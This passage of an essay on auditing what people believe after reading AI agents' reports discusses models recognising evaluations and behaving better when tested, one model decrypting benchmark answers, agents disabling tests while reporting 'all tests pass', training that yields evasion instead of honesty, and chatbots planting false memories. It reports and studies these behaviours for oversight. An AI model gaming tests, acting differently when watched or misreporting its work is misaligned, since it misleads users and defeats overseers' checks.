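The fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is the paper's 77.6% reduction in deception. The test used new dialogues, so memorizing the old ones can't explain it. But training and testing used the same questions, scoring method and kind of simulated buyer. The result shows that a seller can learn to leave a simulated buyer with the right answers to five known questions, but not whether it would also mention a problem those questions don't cover, such as a leaking roof. A model that estimates beliefs can also make mistakes, and training rewards a seller for exploiting those mistakes just as it does for informing the buyer.

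The percentage is also hard to interpret. Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and the original scores on the house task generally lay between −1 and 0.5. If they simply stretched that range, a score of 0.67 means no change in belief, and even the standard seller's 0.49 means that buyers became better informed on average. A 77.6% reduction on that scale doesn't mean that false beliefs fell by 77.6%.

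Tests with new facts, other tasks and a different language model as the buyer would show how far the trained seller's honesty extends. The most informative test would be to have people play the buyer and ask them what they believe, since the training never used human answers.

### Recognizing an audit and acting on it

An agent may also be honest only when it recognizes a test, and current models recognize tests fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them which was which. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three large US companies did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models are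 catching up quickly.

Evidence on whether models act on this recognition is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models all did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well just to pass tests. Telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured had a large effect, in opposite directions for right and wrong descriptions.

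Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 seems more sensitive to being told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it and the earlier Fable 5.1 a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result is compatible with what Hsu and Arnesen found.

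Developers' own tests have the same problem. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that test awareness influenced a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't correct for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

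Belief audits have an advantage here because the auditor questions people rather than the agent. If the auditor waits until real users have finished real work, the agent may see no sign of an audit, whereas a staged task or an unusual pause could reveal one. Hiding the questions is probably more important than hiding the existence of audits, since knowing what a test measures seems to matter more than knowing that it is a test.

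### When to announce the questions

Lazear (2006), *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses an analogy to traffic police to show that hiding the questions is not always best. If the police announce which stretch of road they will patrol, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep the location secret, drivers slow down everywhere when the expected fine is high enough, and otherwise speed everywhere.

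In the ten-belief example, drawing three questions secretly at random gives each belief a 0.3 chance of being on the questionnaire. Misleading readers about any one belief is then worth 1 − 0.3*F*, which is positive unless *F* is above 3.33.

| Penalty for each false belief found | False beliefs left if the agent knows the three questions | False beliefs left if the questions are secret and random |
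| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 |

Lazear reaches a similar conclusion about schools. Announcing exactly what a test covers works better for students who find learning difficult, because a vaguely defined test would not get them to study, while a vaguer standard works better for more able students.

A developer can set the training penalty for false beliefs as high as it likes, which favours secret questions. But some readers will hold false beliefs whatever the agent does, and penalising it heavily for those could train it to fill every report with warnings. If the penalty has to stay low, announcing questions about the few beliefs that would do the most harm is better than spreading secret questions thinly across many beliefs.

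*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that occasional bursts of intense policing can also be optimal. Suppose the penalty is 2 and the auditor can ask an average of three questions per report. The auditor could ask six random questions about each report from half of the projects, tell the agent which projects those are, and ask nothing about the rest. On the checked projects, the agent's expected payoff from each false belief is 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2, so it is honest about all ten beliefs. On the others it is honest about none. The average is five false beliefs per report, compared with seven for three announced questions and ten for three secret ones. However, the auditor learns nothing about the unchecked projects from the answers on the checked ones, so a crackdown can deter misleading behaviour without measuring how common it is.

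### New questions and outside auditors

Writing the questions after the agent has finished is the strongest form of secrecy, since nobody can train an agent on questions that don't exist yet. It also lets the auditor read the log first and ask about anything suspicious, such as disabled tests. But if the auditor asks only about the most suspicious part of each log, the answers can't be used to estimate how misleading the agent usually is or to compare it with an earlier version. Auditors also often repeat the same kinds of questions, so an agent trained on enough old ones may do well on new ones just because they are similar.

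Old questions also become public. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that benchmark answers leak onto the web through papers, blog posts and software discussions. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. An auditor should therefore stop using a question once anyone has published it. Cam's *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (2026) proposes that developers also remove details of specific tests and oversight methods from pretraining data. Cam acknowledges that the case for this relies heavily on intuition so far.

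Secret questions are harder for outsiders to criticize, which is a reason to have someone other than the developer write and keep them. Outside access is still limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, announced in November 2026, in which Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI and assess its internal tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Transluce had to negotiate the terms with OpenAI. Even a fully independent auditor can't protect the measure if the developer keeps retraining the agent until it passes the audit.

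The strictest defence is to keep audit results out of training altogether. This is difficult because engineers who have read the results will probably choose different training data, even if they never feed the scores to the agent.

### The case for training on the measure

Measuring false beliefs helps correct them only if developers act on the results. If an audit shows that an agent's report of "all tests pass" misleads people because some tests were disabled, the developer should train the agent to mention the disabled tests, even though this makes the question about them less useful for future audits.

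Training against a measure can produce real honesty if the measure is accurate enough. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that, under one training method, a model answered the great majority of questions deceptively if the lie detector used in training caught less than about 70% of lies. A more accurate detector greatly reduced lying, as did a different training method when detection was poor. The 70% threshold may not apply to other agents, but a fixed questionnaire that covers three beliefs out of ten can catch at most 30% of the false ones.

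A sensible compromise is to train on some questions and reserve others. Suppose the developer trains the agent on five of the ten beliefs, and the average belief error on those falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If the error on the other five falls to 0.10, most of the improvement has carried over. If it stays at 0.5, the agent has learned only to reduce error on the training questions. The reserved questions should cover different subjects, since rewording the training questions would test very little. Once the developer has changed the agent in response to the answers, the auditor needs new reserved questions.

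It is cheaper to train with simulated listeners and use people for the reserved questions. Reinforcement learning needs new answers whenever the agent changes. At the panel price of $2.86 for ten minutes, one human reader for each of 9,700 dialogues would cost about $28,000 per round. A language model can supply those answers cheaply. A few hundred people can then answer the reserved questions, which would show whether the agent has become more honest with human readers or only with the model.

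## Interviews conducted by AI

Reserved questions can detect only the false beliefs that their author anticipated. An open interview doesn't have this limit, but a skilled human interviewer costs too much for most audits. Language models can now interview thousands of people at once, by text or by voice.

### How an AI interviewer works

Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, published a simple interviewing program that runs on an ordinary language model (they used GPT-4o, from 2024). The researcher writes one set of instructions with three parts:

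1. A topic guide sets the subject, the exact opening question and a rough limit of about 30 questions.
2. Rules of conduct tell the model to follow up on unclear points, ask for concrete examples and put one question in each message. The model must never suggest possible answers, "not even a broad theme".
3. Stopping codes end the conversation. When the model has covered the guide, or the respondent wants to stop, it writes a code that the program replaces with a closing message.

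After every answer, the program sends the model these instructions and the whole conversation so far, and the model writes the next question. The model doesn't always follow the instructions. Geiecke and Jaravel note that current models had trouble keeping to one question per message, so an auditor should read some transcripts before relying on the model to follow the rules.

In the example of the 40 tests, the interviewer might begin by asking what state the work is in now. If a developer replies that the agent fixed the tests, a neutral follow-up would be "What do you mean by fixed?" Not telling the interviewer about the three disabled tests is safer, because then it can't hint at them. The topic guide can still list general areas, such as tests, files and permissions.

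The auditor then has to work out from the transcripts what people believe. One way is to list every factual claim people made about the agent's work, check each against the log, and record who made the false ones. People who never mentioned the tests need a separate category, since silence isn't evidence of a belief either way. People also rarely state a probability in the open part of the interview, so the auditor has to ask for one afterwards.

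A language model can do the coding cheaply, but it makes mistakes. *MimiTalk* (2025) cites a comparison in which AI reached 71% consistency with human analysts on the themes of a set of texts. If people also code a sample of the transcripts, the auditor can correct for the model's errors. Suppose the model catches 90% of the developers who express the false belief and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

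share recorded = 0.90 × true share + 0.10 × (1 − true share)

If the model records the belief in 66% of the report's readers and 26% of the comparison group, the true shares after correcting for its errors are 70% and 20%. The uncorrected difference of 40 points is a fifth smaller than the true difference of 50. This correction assumes that the model errs equally often in both groups, so the auditor should remove anything from the transcripts that reveals which version a person read.

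### Beliefs that were on nobody's list

In *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, Chopra and Haaland (2023) had an AI interview 381 people about why they didn't own shares. Many described what the researchers call an "active investing" mental model, in which investing means knowing enough to pick good shares and avoid bad ones. Economists had paid little attention to this belief. A separate large survey then confirmed that share owners and non-owners think differently about investing. In a later summary, Chopra and Haaland (2025) report that interview answers also predicted people's economic behaviour half a year later, which suggests that the answers reflected views that people act on.

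Geiecke and Jaravel were similarly surprised when they interviewed 466 Americans about what gives their lives meaning. People mentioned pets about as often as religion and spirituality, and a questionnaire writer could easily have left pets out.

A belief audit can use the same two steps, with interviews to find false beliefs and a questionnaire to measure them in new observers. The interviews need few people. If one reader in five holds an unexpected false belief, and half of those would reveal it in an interview, 30 interviews have a 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96% chance of finding it at least once.

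The assumption that half would reveal it is the weak point. When people explain something, they leave out what they take for granted, so a developer who has never doubted that all 40 tests run has little reason to mention it. A task that makes people use their assumptions may help, such as explaining to a colleague what still needs checking before the release.

### Comparisons with people and with forms

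Geiecke and Jaravel asked trained sociologists to compare 20 AI interviews with what a human expert could have achieved in the same text chat. Two sociologists judged each transcript, and on average they rated the AI comparable to an average expert. Because that standard was hypothetical, the researchers also had sociologists conduct real interviews for others to grade. The AI interviews received grades nearly as high as those of the human experts.

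Rogers and Carlsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text-chat interview with either a trained but non-expert human or a small AI model. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from students. Students tended to give human interviewers longer answers to each question, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Only students in the AI group skipped questions. *AInterviewer* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiment, adds that answers to human interviewers scored slightly higher for specificity (3.8 against 3.5), though this difference could be due to chance.

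*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024), an even smaller study, compared six interviews led by humans with five led by AI. Answers averaged 33 words with the human interviewers and 52 with the AI, and the human interviewers committed 94% of the violations of active-listening rules. With only 11 interviews, one talkative respondent or careless interviewer could account for much of these differences.

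Geiecke and Jaravel's respondents wrote 142% more words in AI interviews than in open text boxes, and sociologists thought the interviews gave a deeper understanding of the respondents' views. *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas, Scurrell et al., 2023) tested 399 people and compared AI interviewers with a chatbot whose questions were fixed in advance. According to Geiecke and Jaravel's summary, people were more satisfied with the AI interviewer, but their answers were no richer. Much of the gain over text boxes may therefore come from asking any follow-up at all. This would help auditors, since a fixed "What makes you say that?" is easy to add and can't lead anyone towards a particular answer.

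Software developers may be less satisfied with AI interviews than other interviewees. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 66 respondents generally found a short AI interview clear and practical, but only 13 said the follow-up questions had helped them give more detail, and 19 found the questions too generic.

The AI models in these studies were small or are now old, so current ones would probably do better. A bigger limitation for auditors is that the studies mostly measured the amount of text, its quality and people's satisfaction. Auditors need to know how accurately an interview reveals what someone believes, and a long, specific answer can still leave out the belief that matters.

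### Anthropic's interviews, and what they cost in time and candour

The AI company Anthropic has run the largest deployments. Its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, is a version of its Claude model that helps plan a study, conducts the interviews and helps people analyse them (Anthropic, 2025). In a first test it interviewed 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each about using AI at work. In December 2025 the company invited Claude users to a similar interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026).

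In the first test, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and 97% said the conversation had captured their thoughts well. These ratings can't show whether the interviewer understood people correctly.

Using AI removes most of the cost of an interviewer, but the company still has to pay the respondent. At the panel rates given earlier, 15 minutes of one person's time costs $4.29. A human interviewer paid $50 an hour would add $12.50, not counting time spent on scheduling. Longer interviews may also tire people. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), people who took the shorter of two surveys rated the experience higher, although the same technology interviewed both groups. The system sometimes misheard uncommon words, and sometimes it and the respondent each waited for the other to speak.

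Completion rates are harder to find, and the number of people who took part says nothing about how many started and gave up.

Some people may be more open with an AI interviewer. One week before the 2024 French legislative election, Geiecke and Jaravel's program interviewed 422 voters, and those who preferred the AI often called it non-judgmental. Chopra and Haaland found that a majority of their respondents strictly preferred an AI interviewer to a human one. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, describes early evidence that most people are at least as comfortable with an AI as with a human, especially on sensitive topics. But people who feel comfortable may still not tell the truth, and opinions of AI interviewers vary. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) analysed 15 sessions in which people reflected on such interviews. One participant thought AI might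 reduce interpersonal bias, but the others were mostly sceptical. In the software engineering study, 15 of the 66 respondents raised privacy concerns. A developer who has approved a bad change has an obvious reason to worry about privacy if the employer can read the transcript.

Interview answers can be checked against records. In Anthropic's first test, 65% of participants described their use of AI as mainly collaborative, while an analysis of conversations with Claude put only 47% of tasks in that category. The samples contained different people, who may also have used other AI products, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misdescribed their habits. For its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their own Claude sessions. With consent, an auditor could link interviews to logs in the same way and compare what developers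 say they checked with what they opened.

### False memories of a robbery

An interviewer can also create the false beliefs it is supposed to find. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, then randomly assigned 50 to each of four groups. One group wasn't questioned at this stage. Another filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a falsehood. One of the five was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", though the robbers had come on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script.

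The last group got the questions from a chatbot running on GPT-4, which also commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to confirm answers that fitted the falsehood and to cast doubt on answers that contradicted it. When one participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that the answer didn't match the records. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo, though none of the robbers had one.

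Everyone then answered questions about the video, and did so again a week later. The table shows how many of the five planted details people remembered on average, as a percentage:

| How people were questioned | Same day | A week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not questioned | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

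The scripted chatbot and the form did not differ significantly in the false memories they produced, so asking misleading questions in a chat rather than on a form seems to matter little. The comments had an effect, since the chatbot that made them produced significantly more false memories than either the form or the scripted chatbot. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who worked on the study, said in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them".

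Chan and colleagues stress that the false memories in the last group lasted. That group had as many false memories a week later, but the gap between it and the people who weren't questioned shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 points, because the unquestioned people acquired more false memories during the week. Perhaps the memory test itself suggested the tattoo and the car to them.

The study also reports that the commenting chatbot doubled people's confidence in their false memories compared with no questioning. This result partly repeats the first one, because the averages must include zeros from people without false memories. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1 for confidence, yet the unquestioned group averaged 0.475.

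Nobody designing an audit would give an interviewer these instructions, so we can't tell from the experiment how often an ordinary AI interviewer plants false beliefs. But language models tend to agree with people, and an interviewer that says "That's right" to a developer who wrongly thinks all 40 tests run would be doing much the same thing as the interviewer in the experiment.

A later experiment left out the misleading questions. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article, then either do nothing more, read an AI's summary of it or discuss it with an AI chatbot. Half of the summaries and half of the chatbots mixed in misinformation. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories of the article. In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*,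 Hedrih (2026) adds that they remembered the fewest true points, and that the misleading summary's effect was too small to rule out chance. Each group had only 36 people.

This result is a concern for AI-led audits because a coding agent's report is rather like the summary, and the interview is rather like the discussion. An interviewer that gets a fact wrong could therefore mislead people more than the report under investigation did.

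### Leading follow-ups and summaries

Researchers have begun using a second language model to check AI interviewers for leading questions, but they define "leading" differently. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) counts a question as leading if it suggests a desired answer, builds in an assumption or otherwise steers the person. It labels encouragement and reassurance separately, as support. *SparkMe* (2026) counts anything that adds new content, presupposes something or evaluates the person's answer. "Good, you clearly read the report carefully" could therefore count as support under *InterviewPlayground*'s definition but as leading under *SparkMe*'s.

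An audit should use the stricter definition because of how feedback affected the witnesses, and should apply it to paraphrases too. If a developer says "the tests are sorted" and the interviewer asks "Now that all the tests are running, what's left to do?", the transcript will contain a false belief that the interviewer supplied. The auditor can trace each recorded belief to whoever stated it first, and count only those the respondent raised unprompted.

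Interviewers often finish by summarizing what they have heard and asking whether it is right, but people accept these summaries too readily. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, tested chatbots that helped to conduct a survey. In one version, the chatbot sorted a person's open answer into a category and asked them to confirm it. The paper's 2025 version compares the confirmed categories with those that coders chose for the same answers, and reports evidence of acquiescence, the habit of agreeing that also inflates "yes" answers in advertising surveys.

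To measure how often people accept mistakes in the interviewer's summaries of their answers, an auditor can put one deliberate mistake into each of a random sample of summaries and correct it straight afterwards. Suppose 60% of people accept the mistake. If 10% of the interviewer's ordinary summaries are wrong, and people accept those errors equally often, about 6% of the confirmed summaries are wrong. Asking people to write their own one-sentence summary avoids the problem, though some will write very little.

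### When one company makes both the agent and the interviewer

In the study of 80,508 people, Claude interviewed Claude users about AI, sorted their answers into categories and chose representative quotations. Researchers at Anthropic then analysed the results and reviewed the quotations by hand. The interviews contain plenty of criticism, and there is no evidence that this arrangement distorted the findings. But if an audit of Claude's own reports used the same arrangement, every step would be done by Claude or by Anthropic, which develops Claude.

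If the model that wrote "all tests pass" also interviews the developer, it may accept that claim as an adequate account of the work, skip the follow-up question when the developer repeats it, and code the answer as correct. Respondents may also be more polite about an agent when the interviewer is made by the same company.

Replacing the interviewer with another company's model doesn't show how large this bias is, because one model may simply be the better interviewer. The auditor needs at least two agents and two interviewers, in every combination. The figures here are invented, and show the share of readers whom each interviewer recorded as holding a false belief:

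| | Interviewer from company A | Interviewer from company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent from company A | 20% | 30% |
| Agent from company B | 28% | 24% |

Company A's interviewer finds 10 points fewer false beliefs than company B's when the agent is from A, and 4 points more when it is from B. These gaps differ by 14 points, so the interviewers miss an average of about 7 points when they question people about their own company's agent. If the interviewers differed only in skill, the gap would be the same for both agents. Having different models code the same transcripts would show how much of the bias comes from the coding.

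This test can't detect blind spots that all the models share, and such blind spots are quite possible because the models are trained on much of the same text. To detect them, the auditor needs people to conduct some of the interviews and code some of the transcripts without seeing the model's results.

### Answers that an AI wrote

Respondents can use AI too. A developer who wants to finish quickly can paste the interviewer's question into a chatbot and paste the reply back. The audit then records the chatbot's answer instead of the developer's belief. Suppose 20% of the report's readers do this, and a wary chatbot gives a probability of 0.40 that all 40 tests run. The readers' average falls from 0.85 to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.76. If 20% of both groups use a chatbot that has seen only the question, it will give the same answer in each group, and the measured effect of the report will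 shrink by a fifth, from 0.55 to 0.44.

Fluent writing and pasted text are poor evidence of cheating. In the software engineering study, the form asked people to paste a "transcript" although the interview had produced a summary, and a few pasted conversation excerpts or other material, possibly because the wording confused them. It is better to reduce the temptation by keeping interviews short and plainly asking people not to use AI. The auditor can also interview a random subset by voice or in person and check whether their answers differ from the typed ones. Deleting suspicious answers, like dropping suspicious participants, could make the groups less comparable.

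### Measuring the interviewer's influence

The auditor can test how an interviewer affects people's beliefs by giving everyone the same report and then randomly assigning them to an AI interview, a human interview, a fixed form or no questions at this stage. The human interviews should use the same text chat as the AI interviews, as Rogers and Carlsen's did, so that the effect of the interviewer isn't confused with the effect of typing instead of talking. Afterwards, everyone gives probabilities for the same statements on the same plain form, and then decides whether to open the log before approving the change.

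The statements should include the unrelated falsehood suggested earlier, "The agent deleted the test folder". The results might look like this (again, the numbers are invented):

| Questioned by | Belief error: all 40 tests run | Belief error: the agent deleted the test folder | Opened the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.85 | 0.05 | 25% |
| Fixed form | 0.84 | 0.06 | 27% |
| Human interviewer | 0.78 | 0.07 | 35% |
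| AI interviewer | 0.70 | 0.15 | 45% |

Here the AI interview made people more accurate about the tests and less accurate about the folder, as we would expect if it made them more suspicious in general. Even the improvement distorts the measurement, because ordinary readers of the report aren't interviewed. An auditor could still use the AI to discover false beliefs, but should use the fixed form to measure how common those beliefs are.

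An auditor could test whether the follow-up questions cause the change by adding an AI interviewer with a fixed script, like the one in the robbery experiment. Repeating the whole experiment with readers of an open report would show whether the interviewer alters the measured effect of the misleading report. This doubles the number of groups, so it is mainly worth doing for an interviewer the auditor plans to use many times.

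The human interviews need several interviewers, since one person's habits could be mistaken for a difference between people and AI. The same problem is easier to miss with AI, because a thousand interviews by one model with one set of instructions are still the work of a single interviewer. The auditor has to repeat the test if the model or the instructions change. A second round of questions a week later is also worthwhile, because in the robbery experiment the gap between the groups on the first day poorly predicted the gap that remained.

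## Using belief audits to oversee deployed agents

An auditor can hire readers to test what an agent's report tends to make people believe. To learn how many of the agent's real users are wrong about the work it did for them, the auditor has to question those users while the agent is deployed.

### A thousand tasks from one month

Suppose the coding agent completes 100,000 tasks a month, and the auditor wants to know how often it leaves a user with a false belief about something important. (The numbers for this audit are invented.) The audit could work like this:

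1. As tasks finish, a program picks 1,000 of them at random over the month.
2. A script checks the log of each one against a list of statements, such as "all of yesterday's tests still run" and "the agent deleted no files".
3. Soon after the user has read the report, a pop-up asks what state the work is in, then asks for the probability of a few of the statements.
4. Once the user has answered, the pop-up shows the correct answers.
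5. The auditor publishes the share of users with a false belief, the uncertainty in that figure, and the number of people who didn't answer.

An auditor who samples tasks at random will question heavy users more often than one who samples users at random. If a tenth of the users account for half of the tasks, half of the questions will go to them, and they probably know the agent's habits. The auditor has to decide whether to measure the rate of false beliefs per task or per person.

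Logs show whether the tests ran, but not whether the new code is correct or whether a library the agent chose is safe. The log has to come from the system that executes the agent's commands, since a log written by the agent could have the same faults as its report. If the auditor can't tell whether a statement is true, they should count it separately as "unresolved". Dropping those cases would probably make the agent look better, because work that is hard to check is also easy to misunderstand.

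The delay before auditors ask users what they believe affects the results, because some misled users learn the truth in the meantime. Suppose half of the users who are still misled learn the truth every two days. Asking after one day would find 71% of the original false beliefs, and asking after a week would find only 9%. If an auditor waited a week and found that 1% of users held a false belief, the agent could have misled 11% of users. Auditors could measure how quickly false beliefs disappear by randomly varying the delay between users.

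The auditor can easily correct users when a script has already checked the log. If an engineer has to check it, the auditor must either delay the question or leave the user uncorrected until the check is done. Users who decline to answer should get the correct facts too. If a script can find disabled tests in 1,000 logs, the operator can run it on all 100,000 and alert every affected user. The audit is then most useful for finding out whether people take in the alerts, and what they believe about things the script doesn't check.

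The resulting rate includes mistakes that have nothing to do with the agent. To estimate the agent's part, the operator could add an automatically generated list of disabled tests, deleted files and changed permissions to the agent's reports for a random half of users. If 16% of users hold a false belief without the list and 6% with it, the reports alone left at least some of those false beliefs in place. This comparison deceives nobody, though the operator should give everyone the list once it has proved useful.

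### Users who decline, and users who have left

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 users answer, and 24 of them, or 8%, hold a false belief. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 11%, but it accounts only for chance variation among people who answer. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2.4%, if none of the other 700 users held a false belief, to 72.4%, if all of them did.

The auditor can narrow this by picking 70 of the 700 at random and trying much harder to reach them, with a phone call and better pay. Suppose 50 of them answer and 10 hold a false belief. The combined estimate is

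0.30 × 8% + 0.70 × 20% ≈ 16%

with a range of about 9% to 24%. That is twice the original figure and less precise, but more believable. It still assumes that the 20 people who refused again resemble the 50 who answered.

Some users will stop using the agent, perhaps because it misled them. A survey of current customers would miss these users, but auditors can reach most of them before they leave by picking tasks to audit as each one finishes.

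Requiring consent can also make the sample less representative. The auditor needs permission to read the log, which may contain private code or customer data, and to question the developer. An employer can allow the auditor to read the log, but the developer should decide whether to answer questions.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, shows how to limit the loss of privacy. Automated classifiers processed the conversations and stored only category labels, which the researchers could link to survey answers through an internal user number. For a month-long experiment on emotional well-being, the researchers recruited volunteers and obtained explicit consent, because they believe users should know about such experiments and choose to take part. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished the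 experiment, even with a payment of $100.

### Work that nobody watched

All of this assumes that users have beliefs about what the agent did. As tasks get longer, that becomes less likely.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their abilities by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. They also estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, 27 hours would become about 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

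The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The difference hardly matters to an auditor, because even 12 hours of work is more than most people would sit and watch.

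So the user's beliefs usually rest on a short report. In the real coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. If a task takes 1,100 actions, the report might mention 100 of them, and the user may never think about the other 1,000. On tasks at its 50% horizon, the agent fails half the time, so the user can't safely assume that the unreported part went well.

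Some tasks have no human observer to ask. Suppose that in 400 of the 1,000 sampled tasks, nobody opened the report or the output went straight to another program. The audit's rate then applies to the other 600 at most, and the auditor should publish the 400 as a separate finding. Paid developers could read the unopened reports to show what a reader would have learned from them, but those tasks would still have had nobody overseeing them.

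### False beliefs and missing beliefs

Someone who thinks all 40 tests still run has a false belief. A person who has never considered the tests, and would not be surprised either way, doesn't hold that belief and won't tell a customer that the tests ran, but won't look for the problem either.

People also take many things for granted, which blurs the distinction. A developer may never have wondered whether the agent had deleted the backups, but has been working as though they existed and may be shocked to hear that they don't. This developer held a false belief by the behavioural definition described earlier. The auditor can ask "Had you thought about this before we asked?" and then, after giving the correct answer, "Is that what you expected?" Someone who hadn't thought about the backups but expected them to be there was relying on a false assumption. People aren't very good at remembering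 what they expected, so these answers will separate the cases only roughly.

An audit that counts only false beliefs rewards agents for saying less. Suppose an engineer lists 20 facts about each task that would affect what a careful user does next, and the auditor asks users of two agents about them:

| Average per user, out of 20 facts | Agent with detailed reports | Agent with brief reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
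| Correct belief | 12 | 3 |
| False belief | 4 | 1 |
| No belief | 4 | 16 |

Users of the brief reports have a quarter as many false beliefs, but only because they have far fewer beliefs overall. With either agent, 25% of users' beliefs are wrong, so the brief reports are no more reliable. A developer who trained the agent to lower the number of false beliefs could end up with one that reports only that it has finished.

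Adding the numbers for false and missing beliefs would hide what needs fixing. A false belief suggests that something in the report is misleading. A missing belief may call for a better summary or an automatic alert, but sometimes it needs no fix, since users delegate 27 hours of work so that they don't have to think about most of it. The list should therefore contain only facts that would change what the user does.

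### What can run on every conversation

Auditors can't question every user, but they can use a language model to read every log. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025, and their classifiers found about 1,100 with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, far more than a survey could realistically find. The classifiers also covered people who would never answer a survey, and they showed how the distortion came about. Most often, the AI endorsed what the user already believed. The next most common way was false precision about things nobody could know, and inventing information was less common.

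Researchers can also classify old conversation logs, but they can't go back and ask people what they believed at the time. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why, though the kinds of people who give ratings may have changed.

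However, Sharma and colleagues checked the classifiers against human ratings of conversations, not against users' answers. More than 95% of the classifiers' ratings were within one level of the human rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a rating of "moderate" would meet that standard whether the human chose "mild", "moderate" or "severe". The first stage also discarded purely technical tool use, which could well include a coding session that ended with "all tests pass", so an auditor of coding agents would need a different filter.

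Complaints and ratings cost almost nothing to collect, and complaints can reveal harm that appears weeks later or that nobody thought to ask about. But people complain about a false belief only after they discover it is false. Suppose the agent misleads 16,000 users a month, a quarter of them find out, and one in 20 of those complains. The operator gets 200 complaints. If the agent's mistakes become harder to notice and only 5% of misled users find out, complaints fall to 40, although just as many people are misled. Ratings can mislead the operator. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

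Linking surveys to conversation logs combines some of the strengths of both methods. Phang and colleagues showed ChatGPT users a pop-up with 11 multiple-choice questions and got 4,076 responses. For about 400 users, they could compare the answers with classifier results from their conversations. Users who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which the classifiers found signs of emotional involvement. The classifiers therefore detected something real, but the questions were about feelings and habits, so the answers had no ground truth. The pop-up also appeared only on the website, although the voice feature under study was at first available only on phones. A belief audit could use the same system with factual questions.

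A small number of human answers can show how much a classifier misses. Suppose it flags 5% of the coding agent's tasks. The auditor questions 100 users from flagged tasks and finds that 80 hold a false belief. Among 400 users from unflagged tasks, 50 do. If everybody answers, the overall rate is

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 12.5% ≈ 16%

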